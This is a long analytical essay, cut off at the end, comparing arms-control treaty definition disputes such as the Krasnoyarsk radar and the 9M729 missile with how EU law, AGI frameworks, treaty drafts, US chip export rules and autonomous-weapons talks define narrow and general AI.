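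Officials in Moscow knew that the space-tracking label was hard to defend. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inland, and that the Americans disputed the space-tracking story (Katayev 1986). In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* to stop work on the radar if the United States did the same with a new radar in Britain (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues 1987). As a last resort, they would dismantle the Soviet radar's equipment in return for a promise that neither side would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased, which suggests that they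 did not think this one was.

The Soviets also had a fair complaint. The United States had installed a large phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain, and neither place is on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that it was only modernising older radars on the same sites, much as the Soviets had defended the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13.

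In 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the Krasnoyarsk radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The Soviets stopped construction that October. American officials were willing to help them save face. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* favoured letting them salvage part of the investment for other uses, along with a joint statement on the treaty. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised unconditionally to remove the radar.

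Shevardnadze announced the violation to the Soviet parliament the next month. He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, and implied that the military had misled them. This is hard to reconcile with Katayev's note, written nearly three years earlier. More convincingly, Shevardnadze also said that giving up the radar was saving the ABM Treaty and opening the way to an agreement on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition began in 1990, about seven years after the Americans first saw the site.

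### The end of SALT II observance

SALT II was easier to give up because the United States observed the unratified treaty only as long as the Soviets did. Any finding that they had broken it was therefore also an argument for abandoning it.

Critics alleged many violations. In February 1984 Senator James McClure put a list of them into the *Congressional Record*. *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (McClure, 1984) lists twelve violations of SALT II, nine of the ABM Treaty, and ten violations or circumventions of the Interim Agreement. The charges were uneven in quality. One was that the Soviets were building 32 to 36 Backfires a year, when the CIA counted 30 or 31 from photographs. Reagan's report, which McClure printed alongside the list, adopted only a few of the SALT II charges, including those about the SS-25 and the encryption of telemetry.

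The charge about encryption tested Graybeal's theory that vague terms could help the United States. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and did not specify how much encryption would do that. Graybeal had defended this vagueness in 1979. He accepted that both sides needed clear definitions of what a treaty limited, but thought that too precise a rule could invite the other side "to design around the limitations". He thought general language would leave the United States freer to challenge whatever the Soviets did.

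He was half right. The United States did challenge Soviet encryption, and in 1984 called it a violation. But the vague rule made the accusation easier to make and harder to prove, because the Soviets could answer that the Americans were still able to verify the treaty, and the Americans could hardly show otherwise without revealing which signals they needed.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than on SALT's limits. That November the Air Force put its 131st B-52 with long-range cruise missiles into service, exceeding the ceiling of 1,320. Reagan cited the compliance charges as grounds for the decision, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to it. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The United States would also have had to retire older weapons to stay within the limits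 as new submarines and converted bombers entered service.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had a much clearer definition. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, regardless of payload or intended use. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile within that range, which it later identified as the 9M729.

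Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the alleged method in November 2018. He said Russia first fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher on land. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

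Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister in Moscow, which proved little because a canister doesn't reveal a missile's range. It also charged in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Krepon reports that Russian officials called the dispute a "technical" matter, and that neither the Obama nor the Trump administration accepted this. In February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal, Russia followed, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

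The United States and Russia agreed on what the INF Treaty banned but disagreed about how far one Russian missile, the 9M729, could fly. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector had the right to examine the missile. The Americans described its tests but did not publish the data behind their accusation, so outsiders had to decide which government to believe. The American account is more likely, because it explains the pattern of tests and because two administrations with very different attitudes to Russia stood by it.

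Krepon suspects, though he admits he is guessing, that the Russian general staff wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up, and that the 480 km figure was another cover story. He also points out that the end of the treaty gave the Pentagon the same freedom as the Russian generals. Neither government was prepared to give up much to save the INF Treaty in 2019, whereas in 1989 the Soviet leadership had wanted a further agreement badly enough to demolish a huge radar.

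### Whether ambiguity ruins treaties

The Heritage Foundation blamed the Soviets for the loose terms in SALT I. It argued in 1978 that the technical details of an alleged violation matter less than what repeated small infractions reveal about the other side's intentions. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded from the SALT I record that the Soviets would exploit any ambiguity in SALT II as far as they could, though it considered the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) a valuable forum.

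Pike and Rich agreed that the Soviets exploited loopholes, but thought this mattered little. The United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that were very hard to find, and a single, easily destroyed radar did not threaten them. In their view, losing the ABM Treaty would have done far more harm than anything the administration alleged.

They were right about most of the charges, since nets, shelters and late demolition work had almost no effect on the military balance. The SS-19 was the exception, because leaving "heavy" undefined let the Soviets deploy hundreds of these missiles.

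Ambiguous wording poorly explains which treaties ended. The ABM Treaty contained some of the loosest language of the period, yet it survived both the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and Reagan's reinterpretation. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty banned. The INF Treaty set a clear numerical limit but collapsed over a dispute about the range of a Russian missile.

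The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it helps an enemy plan an attack. Often no arrangement does both, so states build weapons instead. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

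The SALT disputes fit this argument well, especially the Soviet refusal to publish the SS-25's weight. Graybeal described secrecy as a "national asset" for which the Soviets expected something in return. He also described a risk to the state doing the monitoring, since every question the Americans asked about telemetry might show the Soviets what American receivers could pick up.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals much else about the country when the technology is deeply built in. Agreement should therefore be hardest when both are true. They assessed modern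 weapons technologies on both counts and found that the record of cooperation largely matched this prediction.

The Krasnoyarsk radar had two uses that looked alike, but it was a single building in Siberia, so the Soviets probably exposed few other secrets when they let American visitors tour it in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the tour as almost unheard-of. But an inspection thorough enough to establish the 9M729's range might have revealed much about Russia's other cruise missiles.

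The theory explains timing less well. Cruise missiles were about as hard to tell apart in 1987 as in 2019, yet the INF Treaty worked for most of the years between. In its early years, inspectors were on the ground and both governments wanted it to last.

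## Definitions of narrow and general AI in laws and treaty drafts

SALT II defined the heavy bombers it limited but not the medium bombers it left alone. Drafters of AI laws and treaties have similarly tried to define general AI, or the most dangerous kind of it, and left narrow AI as whatever remains. Their definitions rest on four measures: the range of tasks a model can perform, its scores on tests of human abilities, a combination of properties that includes autonomy, and training compute. A small chess program counts as harmless on all four, but the definitions conflict on several existing systems.

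### The range of tasks: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that supply a "general-purpose AI model" to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under Article 3(63), such a model has to display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and be suitable for building into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before releasing them on the market. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must perform them.

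The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission used this simpler test because it decided that it could not list all the relevant tasks. Language matters because a model can use text or speech to communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output brings.

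The figure of 10²³ FLOP comes from a passage in the Act that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough compute to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover. The drafters of START I had likewise set their size limit for bombers with the Backfire in mind. In both cases, officials looked for a number that fit the objects they already wanted to cover.

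The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The European Commission gives examples of models that it would rule out even at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- models for playing chess or video games, and models of weather or physical systems, which don't generate language at all
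- models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, or generate music or sound effects, which do generate language but only for a narrow purpose
- models that sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them

The last group doesn't quite fit the Commission's own test. The Commission treats these models as meeting it because they generate images, but the test requires generating images from text, which a model that sharpens photographs need not do. The mistake is harmless here, since the models are excluded either way, but it shows that officials were relying on a shared sense of what is narrow. They chose examples on which nearly everyone would agree, and did not include a model that transcribes speech, translates it and summarises the result, which might count as one task or three.

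Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on a supplier's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That third is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model.

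The European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models resembles SALT II's five percent test for a new type of missile. But SALT II measured how much the missile had changed, while the Commission measures how much training went into changing the model. A small amount of well-chosen training can alter what a model does far more than a large amount of repetitive training. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule determines only who is responsible for a model. If a hospital adapts a general-purpose model to read X-rays, the original supplier's duties continue, however specialised the hospital's use.

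The Act sets a second threshold for the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute would indicate. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. As with START I's presumption about large bombers, the owner must justify an exception.

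The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the 10²⁵ presumption is still in the consolidated text, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent suppliers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the definition.

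The Act is also much less restrictive than a treaty limiting general AI would be. A company whose model counts as general-purpose has to write documentation and, for the largest models, assess risks, but it can keep the model. An imprecise definition may work well enough when the obligations it triggers are this light.

### Scores across human abilities

Another way to measure generality is to test for it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a method for doing this under the EU Act. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, which does not necessarily share their views. They began with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and cut them to four areas to spare developers some of the work:

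- attention and search
- comprehension and composition
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

An assessor would score a model in each area, compare it with human performance and combine the four results into one measure of generality. Burden and colleagues set no pass mark and don't specify how to combine the scores, though the method can decide whether a model counts as general. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth, and the pass mark is 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.7, so the model counts as general. The geometric mean is 0.52, so it only just passes. The harmonic mean, which a low score reduces the most, is 0.3, so the model counts as narrow.

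A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, so an assessor testing it under a treaty would have to decide which tools and interfaces to allow. Similarly, START I had to specify a bomber's load and flight profile because its range depends on both.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a similar approach to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Their AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities worth ten percentage points each:

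| Knowledge and reasoning | Memory | Perception and speed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Working memory | Visual processing |
| Reading and writing | Storing long-term memories | Auditory processing |
| Mathematics | Retrieving long-term memories | Speed |
| Reasoning about new problems | | |

On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, about 57 percent. Neither scored anything for storing long-term memories.

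The scale is useful for tracking progress towards human-like AI, but it would make a poor boundary for a treaty. It has a clear top score but sets no threshold below it. A threshold of 50 percent would class GPT-4 as narrow, although it could write poetry, explain tax law and program a computer. A threshold of 100 percent would permit a model with perfect scores in nine abilities but no lasting memory. The scale also measures resemblance to a person rather than danger, so a model that could design a pathogen and do nothing else would score close to zero.

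### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for avoiding AGI, which he defines as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. An AI system strong in only one or two of these properties is easier to control and can still be very useful. A self-driving car, for example, acts by itself and drives well but can't do much else. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent, but a person decides what to do with each answer.

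Aguirre would make the rules stricter as a system gains more of the three properties. He would also prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

This is the only one of these definitions that treats autonomy separately, which is an advantage because much of the worry about general AI concerns systems that act without supervision. But autonomy often depends on how people run a model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work unsupervised on a company's computers, and an inspector who examined the model itself might find no difference. The SALT negotiators had the same trouble with a bomber's "mission", which also depended on how the aircraft was used.

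### The treaty drafts

Treaty drafters have mostly relied on compute thresholds. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also defines AGI in words, as AI that reaches human-level performance at many intellectual tasks "without being constrained to a narrow or specific domain of expertise", and requires every party to ban it. The draft prohibits any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP as well, and requires regulation of those above 10²¹. A model could therefore be illegal because of its capabilities or the amount of computing that went into it, but the draft provides no test for whether a model counts as AGI.

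The most detailed proposal came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

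The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes the danger exactly but can't be used as a test, because nobody could safely check whether a system met it. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. Inspectors then never have to establish what the developer intended or what the finished model could do.

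The limits depend on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.

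Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do. They limit compute instead because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a model's abilities before training it. Compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and a developer can calculate it in advance. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the SS-25 dispute shows that governments can argue just as long over a number if one of them can't measure it. The MIRI draft at least lets inspectors see the code and the chips, whereas the Americans never had comparable access to Soviet missiles.

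The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Under optimistic assumptions, those chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and someone trying to cheat with a small cluster would be slow to cross the upper one.

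Developers had already exceeded the upper limit. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft lets people keep using such models, partly because many are freely available and nobody could recall them, but it restricts further training. For a model that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP, the MIRI draft limits further training to one percent of the original compute, while the EU's rule on modified models would take effect only at 33 percent.

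Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run just under the limit would produce a model that once would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and let the coalition's technical body change the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without American and Chinese approval.

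### "Narrow" in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop more capable general models while allowing "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". Their article on definitions covers 20 terms, from "training run" to "AI hardware", but not "narrow" or "general-purpose". MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, also uses "narrow" for permitted applications without defining it. Three other provisions separate permitted models from prohibited ones instead.

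One is a list of approved techniques, which would be the only ones allowed in runs above 10²² FLOP. It would cover matters such as model design, data preparation and training procedure. The list doesn't exist yet because the draft leaves the technical body to write it. It would sort models by how developers make them, but the same methods can often produce either a narrow model or a general one. For example, developers can also use the transformer, the design behind most language models, for protein sequences.

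The exemptions come closer to defining narrow AI. The technical body may exempt self-driving vehicles, "medical technology" and tests of a model's safety, along with anything else its director-general considers safe. An exempt project could train above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or expect approval for a smaller run. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, could each veto an exemption.

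In the variant of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article IV* requires the council to approve each exemption by a two-thirds majority. On a council of only two members, both would have to vote in favour. In the MIRI version, an exemption stands unless a member objects. The difference could matter a good deal for a borderline model, because under the MIRI version a government that was unsure could let the exemption stand by doing nothing.

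Both versions define the exemptions by activity, so they bring back the question of purpose that the compute limits were meant to avoid. "Medical technology" might mean a model that finds tumours in scans, or one that reads all the medical literature, proposes new drugs and plans the experiments to test them.

The research rules have the same weakness. The draft permits and encourages "application-specific" work that doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. It also lists "scientific discovery" as a specific application, which is surprising because science is one of the broadest human activities. The 2023 treaty draft lists scientific research among the areas in which a superintelligence might surpass people. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* avoids the problem by leaving out the exemption for applications,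 which makes its ban much wider.

A division of the technical body would interpret these terms as questions arose. SALT II's negotiators similarly left the criteria for future heavy bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, which never settled them. MIRI's body would have more power, because it could issue rulings without first getting both governments to agree. But either government could veto those rulings, and would be especially tempted to do so in a dispute over an important model.

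Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap like MIRI's and asks when governments should raise it. He points out that a cap on compute alone will not stop progress, because better data and algorithms will keep improving models below it. He recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. This postpones the decision about which models are safe and doesn't make it easier to draw a line between narrow and general AI.

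### Four hard cases

Four systems show how far the definitions disagree.

ESM3 is a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024. It works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. AlphaFold 2, the best-known program for predicting protein structures, took only about 3 × 10²¹. The weather model is hypothetical. It is a larger version of the one in the Commission's examples and takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

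*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind agent. A single model with 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It attempted 604 tasks and reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of them. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The last case is a general model used for a specialised task, protein design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. GPT-6.2's training compute was almost certainly far above 10²⁴ FLOP, since leading models had passed that figure well before 2026.

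| Definition | New protein model like ESM3 | Large weather model | Gato | GPT-6.2 designing proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | Arguable | General-purpose |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | AGI only if it matches people in all ten abilities |
| Aguirre's three properties | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Depends on how autonomously it runs |
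| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Depends on how operations are counted | Prohibited | Regulated | Prohibited |
| Scher and colleagues | Prohibited without a carve-out | Prohibited without a carve-out | No approval needed | Existing model may run |

The definitions conflict most clearly over the protein and weather models. Every definition based on what a system can do treats them as narrow, but the compute limits cover them because they are large. The MIRI draft is inconsistent about the weather model, since one article encourages research into climate modelling and another prohibits a training run of this size. Only a carve-out could reconcile the two articles, and weather is not among the carve-out activities the draft names.

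ESM3 is so close to the limit that its status under the 2023 draft depends on how operations are counted. That draft counts 32-bit operations, but developers usually train large models with 16-bit ones, which are less precise and take less work. If inspectors counted two 16-bit operations as one, ESM3's total would fall to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the model would be legal, though regulated. MIRI's draft closes this gap by counting either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

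Gato is the opposite case, broad but small. It falls well below the EU's compute threshold, so it would count as general-purpose only through the exception for unusually versatile models. A supplier could argue that most of the 604 tasks are variations on video games and simulated robot control, and that scoring half as well as an expert isn't competence. A regulator could answer that captioning a photograph and stacking blocks are plainly distinct tasks. The Act doesn't settle the argument. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train Gato without seeking approval, though research into better agents of this kind might count as restricted work on general-purpose systems.

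Gato is too weak for the answer to matter much, but it might matter more for newer agents of the same kind. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, also plays video games, but it is built around one of the company's Gemini language models. A definition based only on the agent's job would treat it like Gato, while one based on the underlying model would treat it like Gemini.

GPT-6.2 is the hardest case because it is a general model used for a narrow task, protein design. The EU's rules classify the model, so it remains general-purpose whatever a laboratory uses it for. A carve-out for medical technology classifies the activity, and would seem to cover designing a protein that might become a drug. The EU's approach is safer for a treaty, because anyone who has GPT-6.2 for protein design can also use it to write code, translate and help with research, unless something reliably prevents other uses.

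The MIRI draft would nevertheless restrict GPT-6.2 less than a specialised model trained after the agreement took effect. It lets people keep using existing models, though Scher and colleagues had the models of 2025 in mind and warned that more dangerous ones would require controls on use as well as on training. A biologist could keep designing proteins with a general model that can also write software, but a laboratory would need an exemption to train a new model like ESM3. The laboratory would probably get one, because drug discovery is on the draft's list of work to encourage, unless the United States or China objected.

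## Disputes over definitions that AI rules have already produced

No government has yet had to apply a treaty that distinguishes narrow from general AI. But the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just outside the limits. Diplomats have also argued since 2014 about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and they agreed on wording in September 2026.

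### Chips that fit the export rules

The first of the chip rules was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the US Commerce Department's export-control office released on 7 October 2022. An exporter needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip reached both of these limits:

- links to other chips that carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
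- a processing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation

The links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

Nvidia's A100 chip just reached the limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. Officials had apparently set the limits with this chip in mind.

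A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to change just one feature. A month after the rule, the company confirmed it was offering China a new chip, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called this the first reported attempt by an American company to design an advanced processor around the new rules. The A800's links carried 400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, and the chip was otherwise essentially an A100. Nvidia later made the H800 from its more powerful H100 in much the same way.

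An Nvidia spokesperson defended the A800 by saying that it met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The company had a point, because it had built the slower links into the hardware, so a buyer could not restore the A100's speed with new software. But SALT II exempted tankers only if they could no longer do a bomber's job, whereas the A800 could still train large models.

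American officials, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, decided that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Later events supported their judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 became the basis of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models already over the MIRI draft's limit. Nvidia had deliberately designed the H800 to fall outside the definition, which was legal.

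### The second definition and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test a year later. Officials dropped the limit on link speed, the feature Nvidia had changed. They kept the processing score, which they now called total processing performance, and gave clearer instructions for calculating it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They also added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

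The figures in Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reduce to three cases. To sell a data-centre chip to China, an exporter needed a licence, or for some weaker chips at least had to notify the government, if the chip had:

- a score of 4,800 or more
- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score from 1,600 up to 2,400 and a density of at least 3.2

The rule included density to stop companies from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If a company divides a chip with a score of 4,800 and a density of 6 into three equal parts, each part scores 1,600 but keeps the density of 6, so it still needs a licence. The company could avoid the licence requirement by dividing the chip into four parts that score 1,200 each, but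 its customers would then have to connect far more chips.

Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that Nvidia could no longer sell the two chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H20. The table compares the chips under both rules, with densities calculated from approximate chip areas.

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | Processing score | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
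|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | 19 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | 19 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

The H20's score was 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit. To come that close with a density under 3.2, a chip needs an area of about 750 square millimetres (2,400 / 3.2), which is near the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece. The H20 was about as big as the H100 but had only 15 percent of its score. The second definition therefore forced Nvidia to give up much more performance than the first had.

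Neither rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a company is running a finished model, so the H20 was good for serving users, though poor for training. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Officials had added memory speed as a third measure and brought back link speed, which they had dropped in 2023.

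Nvidia had designed chips to fit one limit after another, but the US government then loosened its restrictions for reasons of trade and politics. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would license the H20 after all. In January 2026 it began to consider license applications case by case for chips with scores up to 21,000, as long as their memory was not too fast. These included Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's score.

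### Gaming cards, supercomputers and smugglers

Officials also had to decide how to treat graphics cards for video games, which use similar chips. They exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and that their makers had neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. The company soon offered Chinese customers the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

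The exemption spared ordinary gamers a pointless restriction, but buyers can still put gaming cards in servers. Without the score limit, Nvidia could therefore have sold a far more powerful chip to China by marketing it to gamers.

The 2022 controls also covered chips for Chinese supercomputers and defined a supercomputer partly by the space it filled. According to Tom's Hardware, the machine had to deliver more than 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of high-precision arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, or 1,178 cubic metres. Under a literal reading, a builder could avoid the definition by spreading the same machines through a larger hall. The volume limit was probably meant to keep ordinary computers scattered across a city from counting as one supercomputer.

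Only a new rule could deal with the A800, but smuggling is a matter for customs officers and investigators. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The smugglers broke the existing rule, and a better definition would not have stopped them.

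The American experience supports Graybeal's warning from the SALT years that precise rules can be designed around. But precision also helped officials see exactly which feature Nvidia had changed. They needed only a year to write a new rule because they did not need Nvidia's or China's consent. Treaty parties usually have to agree on any change, and a government whose company had found a gap in the rules would have a reason to refuse.

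### Four definitions of an autonomous weapon

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found twelve official definitions from governments and international organisations.

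The broadest definitions of autonomous weapons describe what the weapon does. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes a Pentagon directive that covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of governments' and organisations' views. Under the Committee's test, a weapon is autonomous if its designers built it to select and engage targets without needing a human after activation.

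Russia argued in its submission to the UN that a definition should not rest on functions alone. It proposed "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", meant for missions without any operator involvement. The words "other than ordnance" exclude munitions, and so probably any drone that destroys itself when it hits its target.

China's definition is the narrowest. It lists five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon:

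- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it starts.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon must have all five traits to fall into the category, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. A designer could therefore keep a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch. It is also hard to see why any army would want a weapon with all five traits, since it could not be sure that the weapon would spare its own soldiers.

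Three existing weapons and one type of software show how much the definitions differ. In *What are LAWS?*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) counts landmines among weapons with autonomous functions. The Phalanx is a naval gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and Sari reports that more than twenty other states have adopted it. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The software recommends targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack.

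| System | United States | Red Cross | Russia | China |
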